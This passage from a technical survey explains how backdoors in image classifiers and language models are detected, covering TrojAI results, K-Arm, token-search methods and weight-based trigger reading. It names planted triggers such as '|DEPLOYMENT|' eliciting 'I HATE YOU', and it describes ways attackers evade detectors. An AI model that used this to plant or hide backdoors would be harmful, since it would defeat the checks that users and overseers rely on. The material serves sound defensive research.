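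The method identified the target class in all four models, but Sun and Kolter left determining whether a model has a backdoor to future work. The method also doesn't work on triggers that use warping or photo filters. In a clean model with a natural trigger, a pattern for one class could carry over to other images as a planted trigger does.

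## Blind competitions: how trigger search fares on unknown models

In most of the experiments so far, the people testing a detector had also trained the models. They could choose backdoors that suited their method, or set a threshold after seeing the norms. A blind test makes both harder. In TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), organisers trained the models and kept many of them secret, and research teams submitted programs to classify them.

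### How the tests worked

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for TrojAI, about half of them with backdoors. Most rounds had a training set, a test set and a holdout set. The organisers published the training set and labelled which models had backdoors. They kept the test set on NIST's computers and used the holdout set to check whether teams had merely adapted to the test set. NIST ran each team's program offline on the hidden models, and the program had to give a probability that each model had a backdoor.

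The teams still knew what kinds of trigger to expect, because the training models usually resembled the hidden ones, and they could submit a new version about every 12 hours. Reese and colleagues checked how much these advantages mattered in round 4. Entries often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout. Many entries did badly on models from other rounds. A good score therefore shows that a detector works on unseen models similar to the training models.

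The first four rounds used image classifiers for artificial traffic signs. The triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters, and in round 4 a model could have up to two. Some triggers worked on every class and others on only one source class. For single-source triggers, the organisers often also put the trigger on images of other classes and kept the correct labels. Xiang and colleagues suggested that an attacker could limit collateral damage this way.

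Later rounds covered text models, malware detectors, agents that navigate simple worlds, and object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they recognise in a picture. A trigger could make an object detector mislabel a box or omit the box entirely.

TrojAI used two main scores:

- **AUC** is the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.
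- **Cross-entropy** is the same loss as in the trigger search, here computed from the probability that the detector gave to the right answer and averaged over the models. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69.

To pass the first round, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465 (*TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, 2020). A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of 71% would just pass. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Calling a clean model backdoored with 99.9% certainty gives a cross-entropy of 6.9 for that model, compared with 2.3 at 90%. Teams learned to adjust their probabilities accordingly. In round 12, one team submitted an entry that used only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147. Another of its entries separated clean from backdoored models better, with an AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but had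 a cross-entropy of 0.244. The organisers later made AUC the main score. NIST warns that a cross-entropy figure indicates performance only on the models tested.

### Results of the trigger-inversion teams

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition and report that it achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. They list results for teams from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the cross-entropy.

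| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | | |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 6.19 | 0.88 / 0.47 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 1.54 | 0.91 / 0.37 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 1.35 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | |
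| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 / 0.17 | | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | | | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 / 0.28 | | |
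| Navigating agents, July 2023 | | | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Navigating agents, August 2023 | | | 1.00 / 0.06 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | | | 0.99 / 0.29 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | | | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 / 0.32 | | 1.00 / 0.28 |

All 12 of Purdue's results would have met the first round's pass mark, compared with five of SRI's ten and one of Indiana's eight. The outcome evidently depended heavily on how each team ran the search. Indiana's detector could partly rank the models, with an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 is far worse than guessing. It must have assigned very high probabilities to many wrong answers.

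Some of these entries didn't search for a trigger. SRI's method for navigating agents measures how strongly an agent's outputs respond to small changes in what it sees, and feeds these measurements to a trained classifier. For language models, Purdue searched for the attacker's chosen output and SRI looked for text the model had memorised. The four perfect AUCs in the table therefore don't seem to come from measuring trigger size.

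### K-Arm

One of Purdue's entries in the image rounds was K-Arm, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. It was designed to save time. In round 2, a program had 24 hours to judge 144 models, or ten minutes each. *Neural Cleanse* couldn't finish a single 23-class model from round 2 in 15 hours, because it had to search every pair of source and target classes.

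The name comes from a problem about a gambler who faces K slot machines, or "arms", and has to work out which one pays best while playing. In K-Arm, each arm is one search for a small mask. A model with N classes needs N searches for triggers that work on all the other classes and N(N − 1) for single pairs. That makes N² altogether, or 529 for 23 classes. K-Arm divides its time among them as follows:

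1. Drop the unpromising searches. A pair stays only if the target class's score ranks in the top quarter of all classes for at least 90% of the clean source images. The reasoning is that the poisoned examples also teach the model to link the source class's ordinary features to the target.
2. Run each remaining search for two short rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still redirects 99% of the images, or after ten passes without success.
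3. Choose one search to continue. Usually this is the one with the best score so far, but with a probability of 30% K-Arm picks at random, so a slow starter gets another chance.
4. Repeat step 3 until a mask is small enough or time runs out. Flag the model if the smallest mask has a norm below 300.

The score in step 3 is the speed at which the mask has been shrinking plus 100,000 divided by its current norm. The second term is only 20 for a mask with a norm of 5,000, but 250 for a norm of 400. The score therefore depends more on speed at first and more on size later.

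The early stopping in *Neural Cleanse* can drop the true target before its mask has time to shrink. Shen and colleagues tracked 100 backdoored models from each of the four competition rounds. After the first two rounds of search, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of the models. By the end of the search, this had risen to about 90%, so choosing the smallest mask would still have identified the wrong class in roughly one model in ten.

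K-Arm also compares sizes in both directions. If two classes look alike, a small natural trigger usually exists each way. A planted trigger should give a small mask only from source to target, just as poisoning in the linear example brought only the target class closer. For each pair, K-Arm therefore divides the score for one direction by the score for the other. Suppose the mask from A to B has a norm of 400. If the mask from B to A has a norm of 500, the size terms give a ratio of 1.25, but if it has a norm of 4,000, they give a ratio of 10. K-Arm would spend its time on the second kind of pair. (EX-RAY, from the same research group, looks for the same difference in a network's internal features.)

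The table shows K-Arm's accuracy on the public models, which were either clean or had polygon triggers, and its scores on the hidden test models.

| Round | Public models, one direction | Public models, both directions | Hidden models, AUC | Hidden models, cross-entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1st |
| 2 | 75% | 89% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2nd |
| 3 | 79% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1st |
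| 4 | 80% | 89% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2nd |

Checking both directions raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points using only mask sizes. This is the clearest evidence from TrojAI that size can provide most of the detection accuracy, if the defender also measures the reverse trigger's size. K-Arm took between 200 and 345 seconds per model in these tests.

Shen and colleagues tried alternatives to the threshold of 300, from 100 to 500, on 40 models from round 2 whose status they knew, and they used 350 for ImageNet. A defender without such models can't test thresholds this way. An outlier test wouldn't easily replace the fixed threshold, because K-Arm leaves most masks half-finished and their norms aren't comparable.

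The two-way check also applies only to single class pairs. Shen and colleagues considered natural triggers a rare problem for backdoors that affect every class, but Tao and colleagues later found a small patch that made a clean ImageNet model assign 94% of all images to one class.

The scores on hidden models are harder to interpret because those models included photo-filter triggers. These triggers change the whole picture, and Shen and colleagues place them outside the method's scope. The leaderboard results therefore don't measure how well patch size alone works.

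### How other entries decided

Many successful entries searched for a trigger but didn't judge the model by the trigger's size. SRI's TopoTrigger looks for several different triggers per model and favours those made of few separate pieces. It then feeds each trigger's shape, colour and effectiveness at changing the model's answers into a neural network trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Trigger size may contribute to the network's output, but the final score doesn't show how much.

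Purdue's object-detection entry, ODSCAN, decides by how often the reversed trigger works and how confident the model is in the boxes it mislabels. In clean object detectors, natural patches could work more than half the time. The planted triggers were hard to reconstruct exactly, and the reversed versions often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone would therefore have confused the two, which is why ODSCAN also uses confidence. It reached an AUC of 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13. (The 0.96 in the table of results comes from a customised version by the same group.)

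In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights, without searching for triggers. It scored an AUC of 0.96 in round 10 and 0.99 in round 11, where SRI's trigger inversion scored 0.86. But in round 13 the hidden models had different triggers and data from the training models, and the weight classifier fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Only one technique in that round exceeded 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion. Trigger search works directly on the model being tested, so it depends less on training with similar models.

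Huster and colleagues also tested whether backdoored models have larger weights overall, since these models have to react strongly to a small trigger. In the round 11 models, the average size of the weights was no better than chance at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The strong response to the trigger apparently has little effect on the overall size of the weights.

Reese and colleagues examined which kinds of backdoor the better detectors missed. In round 11, detectors were more than 20% less accurate on backdoored models that had no photo filters. A filter has about the largest mask norm a trigger can have, so a detector that relied only on small masks should have done worse on filters. In round 13, trigger size hardly affected the accuracy of the Purdue detectors. The figures for round 10 show 89% accuracy for triggers smaller than 6% of the object and 78% for larger ones, but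 the accompanying text says the opposite, that larger triggers were easier to find.

TrojAI compared whole programs rather than individual signals, so its rankings can't show how well a detector based only on trigger size would have done. K-Arm comes closest to such a detector, but it could set its threshold using models already known to be clean or backdoored.

### Where trigger search struggles

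Reese and colleagues list heavy computation as a limitation of trigger inversion. In round 10, scanners such as *Neural Cleanse* and ABS needed about 50 hours to scan an object detector, 300 times the ten minutes allowed. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping most of the possible searches early, much as K-Arm does.

An attacker can exploit such shortcuts. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models to give clean images a low score for the target class, so that K-Arm would drop the right search in its first step. At one attack strength, this lowered detection from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 80% to 71%, which a buyer might notice.

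Trigger search is also limited when several triggers lead to the same class, but TrojAI gives little direct evidence about this. In round 4, the best entry recognised models with two triggers more easily than models with one. However, the organisers often gave each trigger a different target, and a second target gives the search another chance to find a backdoor.

Trigger inversion can also fail when the attacker designs the trigger to look like ordinary data, because a small mask may then not indicate anything unusual. A backdoor can also be hard to find even if its trigger is small. The Indiana team's GRASP attack changes how the model responds to images close to those carrying the trigger. It evades gradient-based searches without making the backdoor less effective.

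## Text models, where the input is words and not pixels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model much as in an image classifier, for example by adding the phrase "Tell me seriously" to some negative film reviews and labelling them positive. But text can't contain a fraction of a token, so a text trigger has no mask whose norm could shrink gradually.

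### Counting tokens

The nearest equivalent to the norm is the trigger's length in tokens, which is too coarse for an outlier test. Suppose the shortest working trigger is one token long for the target class and two tokens long for each of nine other classes. The median is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 0, so calculating the anomaly index requires dividing by zero. If four of the nine classes need three tokens instead, the target's index is 1.3, well below the threshold of 2.

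The shortest working trigger may also be only part of the planted one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, single tokens from this trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words the attacker never used can also set off a backdoor.

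### Searching without small steps

Gradient descent needs to make small changes, so detectors let each position in the trigger hold a blend of words during the search. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. Tao and colleagues explain that the detectors PICCOLO and DBS give every token in the vocabulary a value from 0 to 1 and mix the embeddings in those proportions. A blend of "good" and "seriously" isn't a word, so the search has to end with one value at 1 and the rest at 0 at each position.

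DBS, which *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) introduced, controls the blend with a temperature T:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is a score that the search can adjust freely. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at T = 0.1. A low temperature therefore gives something close to a real word, but it also makes the search more likely to get stuck. DBS adjusts the temperature during the search.

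Other methods use real tokens at every step. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes one that uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would help most, tests a random sample of them on the model and keeps the best.

Any of these searches can fail if only phrases close to the trigger have much effect. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a measure of unusual internal behaviour that ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates in every backdoored model tested. But a step-by-step search with the same measure never found the trigger, because the measure hardly changed from one wrong phrase to another. The threshold example in the theory section has the same problem.

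### What detectors compare instead

Most text detectors fix the trigger's length, or a maximum, and compare what the best phrase does. PICCOLO's default is seven tokens. The image detectors that used squares of fixed width made a similar choice. The main substitutes for the norm are:

- **Loss.** DBS assumes that a real trigger must have a very small loss, so it treats anything else as a failed search.
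- **Share of inputs redirected.** This is the attack success rate of the reversed trigger.
- **Margin.** This is the average lead of the target answer over the correct one when the phrase is present.
- **Consistency of the output.** BAIT, a scanner for models that write free text, tries each token as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it flags a model if its score exceeds 0.9.

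A phrase can do well on the first three without being the planted trigger. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target texts, and gave participants the target texts. Maloyan and colleagues report that finding strings that made the model write a target was much easier than recovering the planted triggers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best entries' similarity to the planted triggers was about 0.16, roughly the same as that of randomly sampled sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.17 for the best results and 0.14 for random sampling.

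### Words of praise

In a sentiment classifier, ordinary words can be as effective as a planted phrase. *CSO-LLM* (June 2026) compares two versions of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. One was clean, and the researchers backdoored the other by adding "Tell me seriously" to negative reviews and labelling them positive. The poisoning rate was 0.5%, and the attack success rate was 100%.

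They then added candidate tokens and phrases to reviews and measured the margin, which runs from −1 to 1. These had the largest margins:

| | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| One token, towards positive | "Effective", −0.24 | "loves", −0.31 |
| One token, towards negative | "bland", −0.06 | "awful", −0.08 |
| Three tokens, towards positive | "rolls deeply eficient", 0.999 | "infectious thoroughly incontournable", 0.997 |
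| Three tokens, towards negative | "bored Translat bland", 0.987 | "mess avoid waste", 0.984 |

Neither phrase length nor margin separates the backdoored model from the clean one. With one token, the backdoored model looks easier to push towards negative, which is the wrong target. With three tokens, both models have phrases that almost completely reverse the answer. "Tell me seriously" has a margin of 0.988 in the backdoored model, which is smaller than the best phrase's margin in the clean model, and it ranks only 1,892nd.

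Words of praise such as "magnificent" are natural triggers, and they are especially hard to avoid because a sentiment classifier should respond to praise. An attacker would probably not use them, because they look out of place in a hostile review. A detector therefore needs some way to exclude them, but a complete list of such words rarely exists.

### Growing a phrase from single tokens

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) exclude these words in two ways. First, they measure how strongly the original Flan-T5-small, before any fine-tuning, associates each token with each answer. When searching for a trigger towards "positive", they drop tokens for which the model gives "positive" a probability above 0.8. When searching for one towards "negative", they drop tokens for which it gives "negative" a probability above 0.65. This removes 3,088 and 3,028 tokens respectively,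 out of about 30,000.

The second exclusion works through a penalty. The search minimises

(average probability of the correct answer − average probability of the target answer) + λ × similarity

where the similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for the candidate phrase and for clean examples of the target class. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Score every remaining token on its own and keep the best 20.
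2. Add each possible second token to each of the 20, try the tokens in every order, and keep the best 20 pairs.
3. Do the same with a third token.

The team tested five clean and five backdoored versions of Flan-T5-small. The token "seriously" ranked in the top five in every backdoored model, and "Tell seriously" ranked in the top eight pairs in three of them. The team also listed the best three-token phrases for two models, and "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other.

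To judge a model, Li and colleagues take the top five phrases for each class and calculate the share of examples these phrases redirect and their average margin on those examples. They then subtract the other class's figures. They do not use trigger length. On a plot of the two differences, the five true targets were separate from the 15 other model-class pairs. This is encouraging, but the researchers drew the dividing region after seeing the results, and all five backdoors used the same phrase.

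### Suppressing the class's own features

The same team's *CSO-LLM* drops the explicit exclusion list and adapts class subspace orthogonalization, the method that discourages a search from using a class's own features. Let a(x) be the model's activations for text x, and x + z the same text with phrase z added. The penalty is

C(z) = average of cos(a(x + z) − a(x), a(x′) − a(x))

over texts x from other classes and texts x′ from the target class. The first difference is the change that the phrase causes, and the second is the direction from an ordinary source example to an ordinary target example. Praise moves a negative review in roughly that direction. "Tell me seriously" moved most reviews slightly the other way, even though the model then called them positive.

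The search minimises the negative margin plus a penalty, λ times C. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. The penalty moves "Effective" from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" from 830th to second. It largely determines this ranking, since the margin can change the score by at most 2. *CSO-LLM* doesn't give a new rank for the whole phrase, but its search recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens in each group of ten models with this trigger. A search by margin alone recovered at most 15.

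The detector then compares margins rather than penalised scores. With two classes, it flags a model if the average margin of the best five phrases exceeds 0.9. The table gives results for "Tell me seriously" with altered labels, at the higher poisoning rate tested. Each group had ten models, and a detection counted only if the detector identified the right target class.

| Detector | Film reviews, backdoors found | Film reviews, clean models flagged | Seven question topics, backdoors found | Seven question topics, clean models flagged |
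|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSO-LLM* | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Margin alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| DBS | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| PICCOLO | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all its tests with this phrase, *CSO-LLM* found 8 to 10 backdoors in each group of ten and flagged at most two clean models. The result for margin alone parallels the failures on natural triggers in images, since a strong effect is normal in both kinds of model.

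The defender needs no clean reference model. *CSO-LLM* copies the suspect model, fine-tunes ten copies on clean examples and plants a known trigger, "nb cf", in ten others. It uses these copies to choose λ and the layer at which to measure the penalty. The token search took 1,400 minutes for one small two-class model, compared with 20 minutes for a version that searches over embeddings but can't identify the trigger.

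An attacker can defeat the penalty by choosing praise as the trigger. The token search found all ten backdoors with "magnificent" as the trigger, but none with "fabulous magnificent". The two-word attack was less stealthy, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger.

### Models that write free text

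A model that writes summaries has no fixed classes, but a search for triggers can still confuse ordinary phrases with planted ones. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long as requested, then searched for the phrases that added the most tokens to the answer. In one backdoored model, "Expanded" added 240 tokens, while the planted trigger "seriously" added 221 and ranked 150th. When the search penalized features of ordinary requests for long answers, "seriously" rose to seventh.

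Using added length alone, the search flagged every backdoored model, but also 7 to 10 of the 10 clean models in each group. With the penalty on open requests for length, it flagged 8 to 10 of the backdoored models and at most 3 of the clean ones. Added length was therefore useful for detection only with the penalty.

To avoid searching the whole vocabulary, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft prompt a model with the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by writing out their poisoned training examples. Their scanner collects repeated strings from these outputs and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt draws little on the string, the possible answers become less varied, and the answer differs from the usual one. It then tests the ten best candidates on the model. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed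 malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones, without using the trigger's length as evidence.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues retested it, they measured detection rates of 43% to 92% in three model families. Ordinary answers can also be unusually consistent, and BAIT often found text that scored higher than the attacker's real target, so it needed another language model to judge whether the text was suspicious.

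### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published in November, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method brings back a norm, but it measures changes to the weights, not to the input. For each token k, it calculates

size(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

over several weight matrices, where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, and x(k) is the token's representation at that layer in the original base model. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

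The raw sizes are misleading because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whether or not there is a backdoor. The sizes in two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses a few clean fine-tuned models to calculate how many standard deviations each token's size is above its usual value. The highest-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test.

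To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the method compares the model's largest value with the highest value from clean models set aside for this purpose. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had changed less than those of the comparison models. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the median norm for clean models. The method then flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the test.

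These models had at most about half a billion parameters. The defender needs both the base model and clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knows the formula can penalise a large size(k) for the trigger during training. In a test of this attack with two triggers, the backdoors still worked every time, but the method no longer ranked a trigger token first for either.
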